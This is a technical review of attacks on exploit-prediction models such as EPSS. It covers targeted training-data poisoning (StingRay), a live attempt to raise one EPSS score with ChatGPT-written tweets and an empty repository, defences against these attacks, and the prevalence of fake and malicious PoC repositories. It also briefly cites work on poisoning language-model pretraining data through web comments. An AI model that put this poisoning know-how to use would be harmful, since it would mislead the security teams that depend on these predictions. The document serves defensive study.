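A small linear example shows why the attack sometimes fails. Suppose a detector flags every CVE that scores 4 or more. One word has a weight of 1.2 and appears three times in tweets about the target, and the database features add 1.0:

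$$1.2\times 3+1.0=4.6 \quad\text{(flagged)}$$

If poisoning cuts the word's weight to 0.9, the score falls below the threshold:

$$0.9\times 3+1.0=3.7 \quad\text{(missed)}$$

Now suppose the databases make the CVE look more dangerous and add 2.5. The same poisoning is no longer enough:

$$0.9\times 3+2.5=5.2 \quad\text{(still flagged)}$$

In general, with a threshold *θ*, a database part *d* and a word that appears *n* times, the attacker has to push the word's weight below (*θ* − *d*)/*n*. This limit is 1.0 in the first case (a 17% cut) and 0.5 in the second (a 58% cut). If the database part reaches 4, even a weight of zero doesn't hide the CVE. The weight has to go lower when genuine mentions of the target use the word more often, so a famous CVE is harder to hide than an obscure one. The example holds the database part fixed, though retraining would also adjust the weights behind it.

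### Why the labels stay correct

Poisoning attacks often depend on getting wrong labels into the training data, which a defender can look for, but StingRay doesn't need wrong labels. In the 2018 detector, the label recorded whether a PoC was public, which tweets can't change. The poisoned CVEs had false features, but they really had no known exploit, so anyone who checked their labels would have found them correct.

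Attackers don't always have this advantage. Suciu and colleagues built poisoned Android apps to attack a malware detector that took its labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, so they had to submit the apps there. They built 11,847 apps from ones that VirusTotal considered harmless, but it classed 1,311 (11%) of them as malicious, and those would have entered the training data with the wrong label for the attacker's purpose.

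Some CVEs labeled "unexploited" will turn out to be mislabeled, however, because an exploit may be secret or may not exist yet, as Suciu and colleagues point out in their later work on Expected Exploitability. This can work against a poisoner. If someone publishes a PoC for one of the poisoned CVEs before the next retraining, its label changes, and the false posts then teach the detector to associate the target's vocabulary with exploitation. An attacker who chooses CVEs that closely resemble an exploitable one runs a real risk of this.

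### Results on four systems

The data for the exploit predictor covered 4,140 CVEs, 268 of them with a public PoC. The predictor used 72 features in four groups: CVSS severity, vulnerability databases, Twitter traffic and Twitter words. The team trained it on 60% of the CVEs and tested it on the rest. Before any attack, its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 40%. The team then simulated 1,932 attacks, each with at most 20 poisoned CVEs, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the features, algorithm and training data.

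| System under attack | Type of model | Attacks | Limit on poisoned examples | Average used | Success | Performance kept (PDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Neural network | 100 | 64 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Android malware detector | Linear support vector machine | 1,717 | 425 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Data breach predictor | Random forest | 2,002 | 50 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |
| Twitter exploit predictor | Linear support vector machine | 1,932 | 20 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |

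Successful attacks on the exploit predictor used seven poisoned CVEs on average and did not measurably harm its overall performance. A defender who relies on monitoring accuracy would therefore be unlikely to notice them.

The 6% figure is rough. Only 268 CVEs in the data had a public PoC, so the 1,932 attacks must average at least seven attempts per target and are far from independent. As in 2015, the team split the CVEs without regard to date, which overstates a detector's performance. The labels recorded published PoCs, while the attacker in the scenario has a private exploit and wants to use it in attacks.

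Suciu and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the attacker's limited leverage. The attacker couldn't change the database features, and if the data held no CVEs much like the target, the attack needed more than 20 poisoned ones. Their comparison with an Android malware detector gives this some support. The detector used the same type of model, and the attack on it succeeded eight times as often, even though the attacker could poison a smaller share of the training data (at most 425 apps, or 0.5%, compared with 20 CVEs, or 0.8%). On Android, the attacker could create new examples and choose their features freely.

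The breach predictor gives cleaner evidence because the team changed the attacker's leverage and kept the model the same. The predictor estimates which organisations will suffer a data breach, using signs such as badly configured servers and blacklisted machines. An attacker who could change few of the blacklist features succeeded in 5% of attempts, while one who could change more succeeded in 63%. Against the malware detector, restricting the attacker to features from an app's manifest, about 40% of the total, cut the success rate from 50% to 32%.

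Images were an exception. When the attacker could alter only a quarter of each picture, success stayed at 70%, and at three quarters it rose to 78%. The team attributes this to smaller changes doing less damage to other predictions, which made them harder to notice. Another likely reason is that neighbouring parts of a picture carry much the same information, so the attacker loses little by giving up some of them. The signals used to predict exploits, such as severity ratings and tweets, overlap less. Limits on leverage therefore probably help most when the features the attacker can't change contain independent evidence about the target.

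### What secrecy was worth

The team also varied the attacker's knowledge, but only for the image and malware systems. On the malware detector, hiding features reduced the attacker's success the most. Attackers succeeded in 50% of attempts with full knowledge, 12% when they knew 60% of the features, and 3% when they knew 20%. Attackers with partial knowledge of the features would have been badly misled, because their attacks worked on their own stand-in models in more than three quarters of cases. Hiding the algorithm's details mattered less (33% to 35% success), and an attacker with a tenth of the training apps still succeeded in 27% of attempts.

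If these results carry over to exploit predictors, FIRST's decision to keep the EPSS model and data private makes targeted poisoning considerably harder. The private sensor labels would add to the difficulty, since an attacker can't train a good stand-in model without them. But a malware detector with 545,333 features is very different from EPSS. An attacker can also compare a stand-in's scores with the ones FIRST publishes every day, and none of the 2018 experiments gave the attacker that kind of feedback.

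### A larger test on real attacks

The most recent test of targeted poisoning on an exploit predictor seems to be in Suciu's doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments* (2021). It used a newer Twitter-based detector that covered 52,551 CVEs. Suciu labeled 1,873 of them (3.6%) as exploited in real attacks, based on evidence from six sources. He trained the detector only on older CVEs and tested it on newer ones, retraining every six months.

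Suciu ran eight versions of StingRay with 289 attacks each. The versions differed in the number of poisoned CVEs, how many of the target's features each poisoned CVE copied, and how closely it had to resemble the target.

| CVEs poisoned | Target features copied into each | Success | Average performance kept (PDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7–8% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 0.97 |
| 500 | 10 | 23–24% | 0.95 |
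| 500 | 50 | 53–56% | 0.87 |

The ranges cover both resemblance settings, which hardly mattered. The number of poisoned CVEs mattered most, and copying more features helped much more with 500 CVEs than with 100.

The 6% success rate from 2018 owed a good deal to the limit of 20 poisoned CVEs, so it isn't a safe estimate for exploit predictors in general. The first training set in 2021 contained 30% of the data, or roughly 15,800 CVEs, and later ones were larger. A hundred poisoned CVEs were therefore at most 0.6% of the training data, similar to the 0.8% in 2018, and the success rates were similar too. With five times as many poisoned CVEs and enough features, the attack worked more than half the time.

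The newer detector also gave the attacker more influence over its predictions. A version that used only the words in tweets scored 0.39 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1, while a version that used only database features scored 0.11. Poisoning the words therefore removed most of the detector's useful information.

The detector was also easy to poison because it recorded only whether a word appeared in tweets about a CVE, which a single tweet can change. Suciu found that even 10,000 random tweets about random CVEs cut the detector's score from 0.35 to 0.20. Counting words, or weighting them by how rare they are, would force an attacker to post more tweets but wouldn't stop the attack.

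The stronger attacks were easier to detect, however. Average performance fell by 13% when the attacker poisoned 500 CVEs with 50 features each, and the damage varied a lot between targets. A defender who tested each new version on trusted data would have a fair chance of noticing a loss that large.

Suciu calls the attack practical because it needs only thousands of accounts to post about hundreds of CVEs. A thousand fake Twitter accounts cost $17 in 2015 and $160 in both November 2019 and August 2021. At the later price, 5,000 would have cost $800. But accounts that cheap lack the convincing histories that the simulation assumed, as they did in 2015.

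Timing may be a bigger obstacle than money. Because evidence of attacks can arrive late, the detector trained only on CVEs that were at least a year old. It also seems not to have used tweets posted more than a year after a CVE's disclosure. If so, false posts would have affected the next retraining only if they were about CVEs nearly a year old. The data averaged about 4,400 CVEs per half-year, so an attacker would have had to poison one in nine of those, then wait up to six months for the result. The dissertation doesn't mention any such restriction on the simulated attacker, so the real success rate could be lower than in the table.

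Suciu worked on the 2015, 2018 and 2021 studies, and no outside team seems to have repeated the attack on an exploit predictor. No one seems to have published a targeted poisoning test on EPSS, which is retrained much less often. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), which evaluated large language models as tools for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, calls the poisoning of public vulnerability data "critical but underexplored".

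### Whether extra posts can lower a score directly

An attacker who can't wait for retraining might hope to lower the target CVE's score just by posting about it, taking advantage of negative weights and averages like those in the 2015 detector. Nobody appears to have tested this on an exploit predictor to hide one CVE, so the argument that it would work is based on arithmetic.

Suppose the detector in the earlier example also gives a weight of −0.4 to a word that is typical of harmless flaws. Two posts containing that word would lower the CVE's score from 4.6 to 3.8, and the detector would miss it without any change to its weights. An obvious remedy is to forbid negative weights on any signal that outsiders can write, so that the two posts would either raise the score or leave it unchanged.

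This closes the gap for features that are simple totals, but not for averages and ratios. Suppose one feature is the share of tweets that mention an exploit, with a weight of 4. If three of six tweets mention one, the feature adds 2.0 to the score. After six more tweets that don't, the share is three in twelve and the feature adds only 1.0, so the score falls even though the weight is positive. Some classifiers also divide all of a CVE's features by their combined size before scoring, which turns every total into a kind of ratio.

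So the remedy works only if the weights can't be negative and the features themselves can't fall when someone adds a post. Totals and yes/no flags, such as the three Twitter counts and the GitHub flag in EPSS version 3, meet the second condition. But EPSS uses decision trees, which have no single weight per feature, and an ordinary tree may well give a lower output above some number of posts than below it. The equivalent rule for a tree is that more posts must never lower the output when everything else stays the same.

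A monotone model's score can only rise or stay level as material is added. *More Is Never Less* (2026) proposes monotone learning as a practical defence against additive attacks, in which the attacker adds material to a case. In exploit predictors, it does not stop StingRay, because a weight that falls from 1.2 to 0.9 is still positive and the model stays monotone. It also discards information, since some words do indicate that a flaw is harmless.

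The rule would also make decoys harder to catch, because a strictly monotone model can't lower a CVE's score in response to a flood of posts from week-old accounts, as a defender might want. It also wouldn't protect a CVE's percentile, which falls whenever other CVEs overtake it. Posts about other CVEs could therefore still cause anyone who patches by rank to miss the target.

### Three defences and their costs

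Suciu and colleagues tested three existing or adapted defences against the successful attacks. Each tries to find and remove the poisoned examples before training.

| Defence | How it picks examples to remove | Attacks undone on the exploit predictor | Performance kept (PDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micromodels | Small models, each trained on a different period, vote on every example | 0% | 0.33 |
| RONI (reject on negative impact) | Removes examples that make the model worse overall | 0% | 0.97 |
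| Targeted RONI | Removes examples that push one known error in the wrong direction | 40% | 0.67 |

Micromodels work on the principle that an attack is brief and so can affect only a few of the small models. On the exploit predictor they identified the poisoned CVEs, but they also marked a large share of the truly positive ones as suspicious, probably because positives were so rare. The training set held about 160 of them, so ten periods would have left each small model with 16. Removing the CVEs marked as suspicious cut the F1 score from 40% to roughly 13%, and a detector that weak misses the target exploit anyway. The method worked much better on the breach predictor, whose features follow organisations over time, where it undid 55% of the attacks and kept 91% of performance.

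RONI trains the model with and without each example and rejects those that do noticeable harm. StingRay is designed to do almost no harm overall, so RONI found nothing to reject. RONI is also slow because it needs extra training runs for every example, and it didn't finish in the time allowed on some of the data.

Targeted RONI, which the team adapted for this study, measures only the effect on the target. It undid 40% of the attacks but cut the F1 score to about 27%. It also requires the target and its correct label, which a defender would have only after learning that the detector had missed a real exploit, so the method is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. The team suggests that it worked this well because the attacks used few CVEs and the attacker had little leverage, so each poisoned CVE needed more influence. They also expect attackers to adapt by making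 each poisoned CVE less influential. The 40% may rest on few cases, since their closer study of RONI used between 13 and 25 targets per system.

Limiting attackers' influence over the training data looks more promising than cleaning the data afterwards. Suciu found that the 2021 detector scored 0.32 when trained only on tweets from the most informative 10% of users (13,906 accounts), compared with 0.31 when trained on tweets from all users. But like the test of a similar list from 2015, this one used clean data, and the dissertation doesn't report StingRay's success rate against the restricted detector.

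A defender could also try to identify in advance which predictions are easy to overturn. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies how well a linear model's prediction for one case withstands tampering with the training data. Calculating this exactly is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the paper calculates lower and upper bounds instead. With such bounds, a security team could give extra attention to CVEs just below the threshold whose scores would be easy to change. The paper assumes a weaker attacker than most earlier work on linear models did, so its guarantees may not hold against StingRay.

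For signals from the wider web, the closest recent work is *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which examines how people could plant text in language models' training data through public comments. It suggests handling comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new comments. All three defenses would suit the web mentions that EPSS uses, though the last would miss comments posted before the first copy was made.

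## A live test that raised one EPSS score

The attacks described so far were simulations on predictors that the researchers had built or rebuilt. Ido Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, tried to change a score in the live EPSS. In December 2024, Ikar reported that the score of CVE-2017-1235 had risen from 0.1 to 0.14 and its rank from the 41st percentile to the 51st. The rise was tiny, and there is a fair chance that the test didn't cause it.

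CVE-2017-1235 is a flaw in IBM WebSphere MQ 8.0, software that passes messages between business programs. A logged-in user can make part of a client program stop early, which may interrupt a service. IBM disclosed it in September 2017, and its severity score is 6.5 out of 10. Ikar chose it because GitHub held no exploit code for it and hardly anyone had mentioned it on Twitter, so new signals would stand out.

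Ikar had ChatGPT write random tweets about the flaw, though the write-up doesn't give a number. Ikar then created a GitHub repository with the CVE and the word "exploit" in its name. It contained only an empty Python file. In effect, Ikar was trying to turn a neglected flaw into a decoy by evasion, changing only the inputs for one CVE.

### What 0.1 means

The 0.1 score probably doesn't mean 10%, because a CVE at 10% ranks far above the 41st percentile. In FIRST's figures for October 2023, only 3,735 of the 139,473 CVEs with severity ratings scored 10% or more, which puts a 10% score at about the 97th percentile. Most readers would still take 0.1 to mean 10%, since EPSS scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploit Assessment Tool EPSS Exposed to Adversarial Attack* repeated the figure without a unit.

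The numbers make sense as percentages, 0.10% and 0.14%. Many sites show EPSS scores that way, including GitHub since October 2024, and a percent sign is easy to lose when copying a figure.

Later scores for the same CVE support this reading. The tracking site cvefeed listed a score of 0.35 in June 2025 on its page *IBM WebSphere MQ Denial of Service Through Premature Thread Termination* (2017). The score was 0.0060 in May 2026 on an exploit tracker's page, *CVE-2017-1235* (2017), and 0.006 a month later on Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2017-1235*.

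| When | Score as printed | As a percentage | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.1 | 0.10% | 41st |
| After the test | 0.14 | 0.14% | 51st |
| June 2025 | 0.35 | 0.35% | 57th |
| May 2026 | 0.0060 | 0.60% | 70th |
| June 2026 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 70th |

If the score after the test had really been 14%, it would have fallen fortyfold by June 2025 while the CVE moved up the ranking. EPSS changed versions in between, but no plausible change of scale would explain both.

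### How far the score was from mattering

Jacobs and colleagues found that EPSS version 3, the model in use during the test, balanced precision and recall best at a threshold of 0.36. After the test, CVE-2017-1235's score was about 1/257 of that threshold.

The total *z* that the trees add up gives a fairer measure of the distance, because a fixed step in *z* moves a low score very little. It can be worked out from any score:

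$$z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.10% corresponds to a *z* of −6.91, 0.14% to −6.57 and 36% to −0.58. The score therefore rose by 0.34 in *z*, about 5% of the 6.33 needed to reach 36%. Even on the wrong reading, a rise from 10% to 14%, the score would have stayed well below 36%.

The change in rank looks larger than the change in score because so many CVEs had scores crowded together just above 0.10%. Rising ten percentile points moved this CVE past more than 20,000 others, but a team working down the list from the top would still have had to deal with almost half of all published CVEs before reaching it.

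The same step could push a CVE that starts near the threshold over it, since adding 0.34 to *z* raises a score from 30% to 37.5%. But such a CVE would be hard to raise in the way Ikar tried, because most CVEs that score 30% probably have public exploit code already, and a second repository adds nothing.

### How boosted trees respond to fake signals

Extra posts can stop mattering too. In the linear 2015 Twitter detector, each extra unit of a feature moved the score by the same amount, whereas a tree only checks which side of a split a value falls on. Take two invented trees of the kind EPSS uses:

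| Tree | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | No exploit code on GitHub | −0.10 |
| A | Exploit code on GitHub, fewer than 10 references | +0.15 |
| A | Exploit code on GitHub, 10 or more references | +0.60 |
| B | Fewer than 5 posts in the last 30 days | −0.05 |
| B | 5 to 49 posts | +0.05 |
| B | 50 posts or more | +0.20 |

Suppose the constant and all the other trees add up to −6.76 for an old CVE with three references. With no exploit code and no posts, its score is:

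$$z=-6.76-0.10-0.05=-6.91,\qquad p=0.10\%$$

Fake signals then have these effects:

| Fake signals | Tree A | Tree B | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | −0.05 | −6.91 | 0.10% |
| 1 repository | +0.15 | −0.05 | −6.66 | 0.13% |
| 100 repositories | +0.15 | −0.05 | −6.66 | 0.13% |
| 1 repository and 4 posts | +0.15 | −0.05 | −6.66 | 0.13% |
| 1 repository and 5 posts | +0.15 | +0.05 | −6.56 | 0.14% |
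| 1 repository and 50 posts | +0.15 | +0.20 | −6.41 | 0.16% |
| 1 repository and 5,000 posts | +0.15 | +0.20 | −6.41 | 0.16% |

The yes/no feature switches on with the first repository, so the other 99 have no effect. The first four posts do nothing, the fifth raises the score, and posts after the fiftieth have no further effect. The real version 3 had 65 trees and three Twitter counts, so its score would have changed in more steps as posts were added, but it would still have stopped changing after the last step. A flood of the size simulated in 2015 would therefore have achieved no more on a single CVE than one just big enough to pass the highest split.

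The same signal can also change the score by different amounts for different CVEs. If the example CVE had 12 references, one fake repository would make tree A add 0.60, and the score would double to 0.20%.

A burst of posts would have dropped out of the shortest Twitter count after a week and the longest after three months, after which the score would have returned to its original value. But a fake repository counts for as long as it stays up and EPSS accepts it.

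If EPSS stops collecting tweets and holds the counts at zero, tree B adds −0.05 for every CVE, no matter how much people post.

### Whether the fake signals caused the rise

The tweets almost certainly had no effect, because the EPSS team had lost access to Twitter data in July 2023, more than a year before Ikar published. Ikar describes the model's inputs as they stand in the version 3 paper, which came out before the team lost access. The remaining explanation is the repository, but it could have raised the score only if the classifier that sorts repositories for EPSS classified an empty file as exploit code. The test itself can't separate the two effects because Ikar changed both signals together.

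Ikar acknowledges that something else could have raised the score but thinks it unlikely, because the CVE's score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. This is a reasonable argument against random drift but a much weaker one against a change that affected many CVEs at once. Such a change happened on 17 December 2024, a day or two before Morphisec published the post.

The closest match is in cvelogic's *CVE-2017-1300*. That CVE's score had also been flat since version 3 came into use in March 2023, and on 17 December it rose from 0.12% to 0.16%, the same 0.04 percentage points as in Ikar's test. Nobody is known to have planted anything about it. cvelogic's histories of *CVE-2017-15974*, *CVE-2017-0197* and *CVE-2017-12170* also show changes that day, but its history of *CVE-2017-1207* shows none.

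| CVE | Before 17 December 2024 | After | Change in *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-1300 | 0.12% | 0.16% | +0.29 |
| CVE-2017-15974 | 0.22% | 0.34% | +0.44 |
| CVE-2017-0197 | 15.77% | 64.27% | +2.26 |
| CVE-2017-12170 | 0.16% | 0.14% | −0.13 |
| CVE-2017-1207 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0 |
| CVE-2017-1235 (Ikar's test, date of change not given) | 0.10% | 0.14% | +0.34 |

Version 3 stayed in use until March 2025, so a new version doesn't explain the shift, and the maintainers don't seem to have published an explanation. Five CVEs are too few to show how much of the catalogue the shift affected. At least one of the five was unaffected, so Ikar's could have been too.

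The date of the rise would largely settle what caused it, but the text of Ikar's post doesn't give it. cvefeed lists two GitHub repositories for CVE-2017-1235, one created on 12 July 2024 and the other on 9 November. EPSS updates daily, so a repository that affected the score should have raised it within days. If the score rose in July or November, the December shift is irrelevant and Ikar's explanation looks good. If it rose on 17 December, more than five weeks after the later repository appeared, the test probably didn't cause it.

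The two repositories raise another problem. Ikar says that GitHub had no exploit code for the CVE when the test began. If someone else created the July repository and EPSS had accepted it, the feature was already on and Ikar's repository could not have changed it. Ikar may also have created both.

A change to the CVE's own record could also explain the rise. On 21 November 2024 someone, or more likely an automated process, added three references that duplicated links already there. The number of references was the most influential single feature in EPSS version 3. If EPSS counted entries without removing duplicates, the count would have doubled from three to six without anyone trying to manipulate it. The timing fits a rise in late November better than one in mid-December.

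Ikar's result is therefore compatible with the empty repository having worked, and about equally compatible with it having done nothing.

### What a controlled test would need

The simplest fix would be to watch similar CVEs that nobody had touched and subtract their change:

$$\text{effect}=\overline{\Delta z}_{\text{manipulated}}-\overline{\Delta z}_{\text{untouched}}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change in *z* over the same days. If Ikar's score rose on 17 December, the five CVEs in the table can serve as a crude comparison group. Their median change was 0.29, which leaves 0.05 of the original 0.34 for the test to explain. (The median is safer than the average here, because CVE-2017-0197 moved so much.)

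In a proper version of the test, researchers would choose the CVEs in advance, match them on starting score, age and vendor, and randomly assign them to four groups that received only a repository, only mentions, both or neither. They would also remove the fake signals afterwards. If the scores then fell back while those of the untouched group didn't, that would be much stronger evidence than the rise alone.

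The test wouldn't have to be large. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *n* is the number of CVEs per group, *δ* the effect and *σ* the typical spread of changes between CVEs. With an effect of 0.34 and a spread of 0.3, which is a guess based on the smaller changes in the table, 13 CVEs per group would be enough. An effect half that size would need 50.

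A researcher would have to watch the scores for weeks. In cvelogic's histories, the scores of all five CVEs changed on 29 March 2025 and again the next day, when three returned to exactly their earlier values. *Patch Tuesday* (2025), by the security monitoring company Expel, reports that the scores of nearly 5,000 CVEs rose by 10% or more in two days in late November 2025. If a researcher had planted a signal just before such a jump and watched only one CVE, the signal would have appeared to work.

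But a live test of this size would put dozens of false exploits into sources that other people use. Even Ikar's single repository is still listed. cvefeed counted it as one of two public exploits for the CVE in June 2025, and the exploit tracker still showed it in 2026, though labelled as a stub.

The maintainers could get a better answer without planting anything. They could take one day's data, switch the GitHub feature from 0 to 1 for thousands of CVEs and run the model again. Nothing else would differ, so the change in each score would be the effect of that feature, and the results would also show which kinds of CVE were most exposed. They would need a separate check to find out whether the classifier accepts empty or fake repositories.

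Outsiders can't run this experiment. In a 2022 critique, CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that only a handful of people could see EPSS's code and data. FIRST says in its FAQ that some commercial partners don't allow their data to be shared, and that the infrastructure behind the model is complicated. Those are obstacles to releasing EPSS, but the maintainers could still run the experiment and publish the result.

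### What EPSS's maintainers have said

Neither FIRST nor the EPSS team seems to have replied to Ikar in public. Infosecurity Magazine's report quotes only Ikar.

FIRST's FAQ doesn't discuss manipulation. It attributes score changes to "intelligence around the vulnerability changing", which is true of most changes but doesn't distinguish planted signals from genuine ones. To explain why people should trust EPSS, FIRST says the team trains models on data up to a past date and checks their predictions against what happened next. This is a good test of accuracy under ordinary conditions, but it can't measure resistance to manipulation unless the historical data contains manipulation that the team knows about.

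FIRST says a particular score may be wrong, but across many CVEs with the same features the scores should tend towards the true probability. That defence assumes the features are genuine. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 old CVEs with exploit code on GitHub are attacked in the next 30 days. A score of 0.2% is then right for that group, but a CVE with an empty repository is in the group by mistake. One such CVE barely affects the group's average, so the model can stay well calibrated while that CVE's score is wrong.

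The most direct official statement is still the argument Jacobs and colleagues made in 2023, more than a year before the test, that EPSS's many sources limit an attacker's leverage. Ikar's result, if real, doesn't contradict it. The test changed or tried to change two of the signals most open to outsiders and got the score 5% of the way to the threshold, which is roughly what one would expect if leverage is limited and an old CVE has few other signals raising its score.

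Empirical Security's *Trojan RAT* comes closest to discussing faked signals, though it is about malware hidden in fake exploits. It explains that threat intelligence teams usually look for repositories that mention a CVE and treat them as exploits, and it presents the company's own exploit-identification model as a better method. A simple search for CVE mentions would presumably have counted Ikar's empty file as an exploit.

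Ikar advises monitoring EPSS scores and investigating any significant change. That would not have caught this test, since few teams would set an alarm for a change of 0.04 percentage points, and an alarm that sensitive would have gone off for thousands of CVEs on days like those in November 2025. Ikar's other suggestion, to combine EPSS with other evidence such as how critical a system is, is more useful, and FIRST recommends much the same.

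### What versions 4 and 5 changed

Tweets were probably already useless for influencing EPSS when Ikar tried them. Version 4 added web mentions, and planting those would take more than a Twitter account, at least on sites with editors.

EPSS scores and thresholds also aren't comparable across versions. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS*, the relationship between thresholds and workload shifted in version 4, probably because the training data now included malware activity. A threshold of 0.36 selects a different set of CVEs than it did in version 3. Version 5 recalibrated the probabilities in June 2026, and the score of CVE-2017-1300 rose from 0.18% to 0.66% on the day of the change.

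If the empty repository still counted under version 4, it added little to the score. In June 2026, shortly before version 5, CVE-2017-1235 had an EPSS score of 0.6%, at the 70th percentile. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2017-1236* listed a similar flaw in the same IBM product at 0.5%, at the 64th percentile. The two flaws also differ in other ways, such as the affected version of the software, so even that small gap may have another cause.

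Only the repository part of the test is still worth repeating. The improved exploit-code classifier in version 5 is less likely to classify an empty file as exploit code, but Empirical Security hasn't published the classifier's error rate on fakes, and nobody seems to have repeated Ikar's test on either newer version.

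## Empty, fake and malicious exploit repositories, and how they are screened

Many GitHub repositories name a CVE but, like Ikar's, contain no exploit for it. They matter because GitHub has become one of the main places to publish exploit code. According to Empirical Security, Jay Jacobs of the EPSS team first noticed this shift at the start of 2021, and it has sped up since. Editors check submissions to older archives such as Exploit-DB, but nobody checks new GitHub repositories, so both real and fake exploits appear as soon as someone uploads them.

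### Why counting repositories is weak evidence

For *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) used the usual GitHub search for CVE identifiers to make three collections between 2022 and 2024. They gathered 92,602 repositories that named CVEs from 2016 to 2024, but only 20,423 were unique (20,433 in the abstract). The rest were forks, mirrors and repeated uploads.

Some results were copies of all or most of the National Vulnerability Database. A program that treated each result as an exploit would wrongly conclude that almost every CVE had one. GitHub could not identify a programming language for 66,052 of the repositories, in some cases because the only file was a README, the introductory text that GitHub shows on a repository's front page.

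Searching the pages that CVE records link to has the same weakness. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, looked at a GitHub project that marks a CVE as having a PoC if a linked page contains strings such as "PoC". The project misses PoCs on pages that don't use those strings and accepts pages that use them but contain no PoC.

A count of repositories therefore partly measures how often people have copied existing ones, and copying takes a couple of clicks. Copies don't affect a yes/no feature like the one in EPSS version 3.

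### What VulnCheck's reviewers rejected

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, has people examine GitHub repositories before adding them to its exploit database. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the team accepted about 51% of GitHub exploits over the previous couple of years and about 45% in 2026, up to mid-August.

After that six-point fall, the team rejects 122 repositories for every 100 it accepts, up from 96. By mid-August it had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups from all sources, 87% of the total for all of 2025, or about 39% more per month. If the number of GitHub repositories it reviewed grew at the same pace, monthly rejections rose by 56% and acceptances by 23%, so the number of real exploits was growing too.

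The most common fault was a lack of exploit code. Some of these repositories were placeholders for exploits that never came, while others contained only a summary of the flaw, often written by AI, or a script that checks whether a system is vulnerable without attacking it. The second most common fault was AI-written code that looks like an exploit but doesn't work. The team also rejected malware, links to paid downloads, deliberately unreadable code, and forks of other people's work. Since even forks of working exploits were rejected, somewhat more than 45% of the repositories may have contained real exploit code.

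Peterson writes that people often make AI-written fakes to spread disinformation, build a reputation or improve a CV. The malicious repositories install malware on the computers of people who run the code, and the paid links are cryptocurrency scams. Of these motives, only disinformation could include misleading a predictor, and Peterson doesn't say whom it targets. The review doesn't show that anyone was trying to change a score.

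Fake repositories can affect scores whether their authors meant to mislead people or to impress an employer. Peterson says many commercial products use GitHub PoCs as signs of risk without checking or filtering them.

EPSS is probably less exposed than those products, partly because of where the fakes appear. Peterson says an influx of AI-written content follows almost every CVE that has both public attention and a working PoC. One example is CVE-2026-55200, a memory flaw in the networking library libssh2, for which someone published a working PoC the day after disclosure. For such CVEs a yes/no feature is already on, so the fakes don't change it. They do more harm to a model that counts repositories. They would also matter for a flaw that has public attention but no real exploit yet, because the first fake a model accepted would switch the feature on.

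### Estimates of how many repositories are malicious

A malicious repository attacks the person who runs its code, but it may still contain a real exploit. Datadog Security Labs exposed 49 GitHub repositories that a group it calls MUT-1244 had filled with altered versions of PoCs. In one of them, the group had added a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency and stole data to genuine exploit code for CVE-2020-1938, a flaw in the Apache JServ Protocol. *ChocoPoC Malware* (River, 2026) summarises a campaign in which the malware was in Python packages that the PoC listed as dependencies, not in the exploit file. A predictor that counts such repositories as exploit code isn't necessarily wrong, since the exploit may work.

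Published estimates of the share of exploit repositories that are malicious range from about 2% to about 10%, and all come from the same three researchers at Leiden University. The first appeared in *How security professionals are being attacked* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022).

| Estimate | Repositories | What counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first version | 47,313, forks included | Automatic matches, including any blacklisted internet address in the code | 10.3% |
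| Revised version of the 2022 study | 47,285, forks included | Similar signs, with very few internet addresses | 1.9% |
| 2025, automatic | 20,423, duplicates removed | Any program, link or address flagged by an outside service | 9.6% |
| 2025, after manual checks | 20,423, duplicates removed | Programs and links that an analyst confirmed as malicious | 2.5% |

Internet addresses explain most of the drop between the two versions of the 2022 study. An exploit shouldn't normally contain a fixed public address, because its author can't know whose system a user will test, so an address may show that the code is secretly contacting its author. But addresses also appear in comments and help text, and the first version could not separate these from addresses the code contacts. The count fell from 2,864 blacklisted addresses in the first version to 22 malicious ones in the revision. The revision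 also includes 41 repositories with hidden code from a researcher's experiment that measured how many people run a stranger's exploit without reading it.

In 2025 the researchers took a sample of repositories that their tool had flagged. It included 312 with programs or links that they could send to VirusTotal, which flagged something in 101 of them. An experienced analyst confirmed 33. Applying that rate to all 4,839 repositories with programs or links gives the 2.5%:

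$$\frac{33}{312}\times 4{,}839\approx 510,\qquad \frac{510}{20{,}423}\approx 2.5\%$$

(The paper rounds the first fraction down and gets 508.) The two high figures in the table count automatic matches, most of which turned out to be wrong when someone checked. The best estimate is 2.5%, but with only 33 confirmed cases, sampling error alone allows anything from about 1.7% to 3.3%. The researchers also call it a lower bound because they left out internet addresses and encoded text. They found nothing malicious in 100 repositories that the tool had not flagged, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to 3% among the other 13,900 or so.

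Even if malware were twice as common as estimated, it would be a small problem for predictors compared with the 55% of repositories that VulnCheck rejected. The Leiden figures also provide little information about empty repositories, because the researchers first excluded any of size zero.

### How Empirical Security screens repositories

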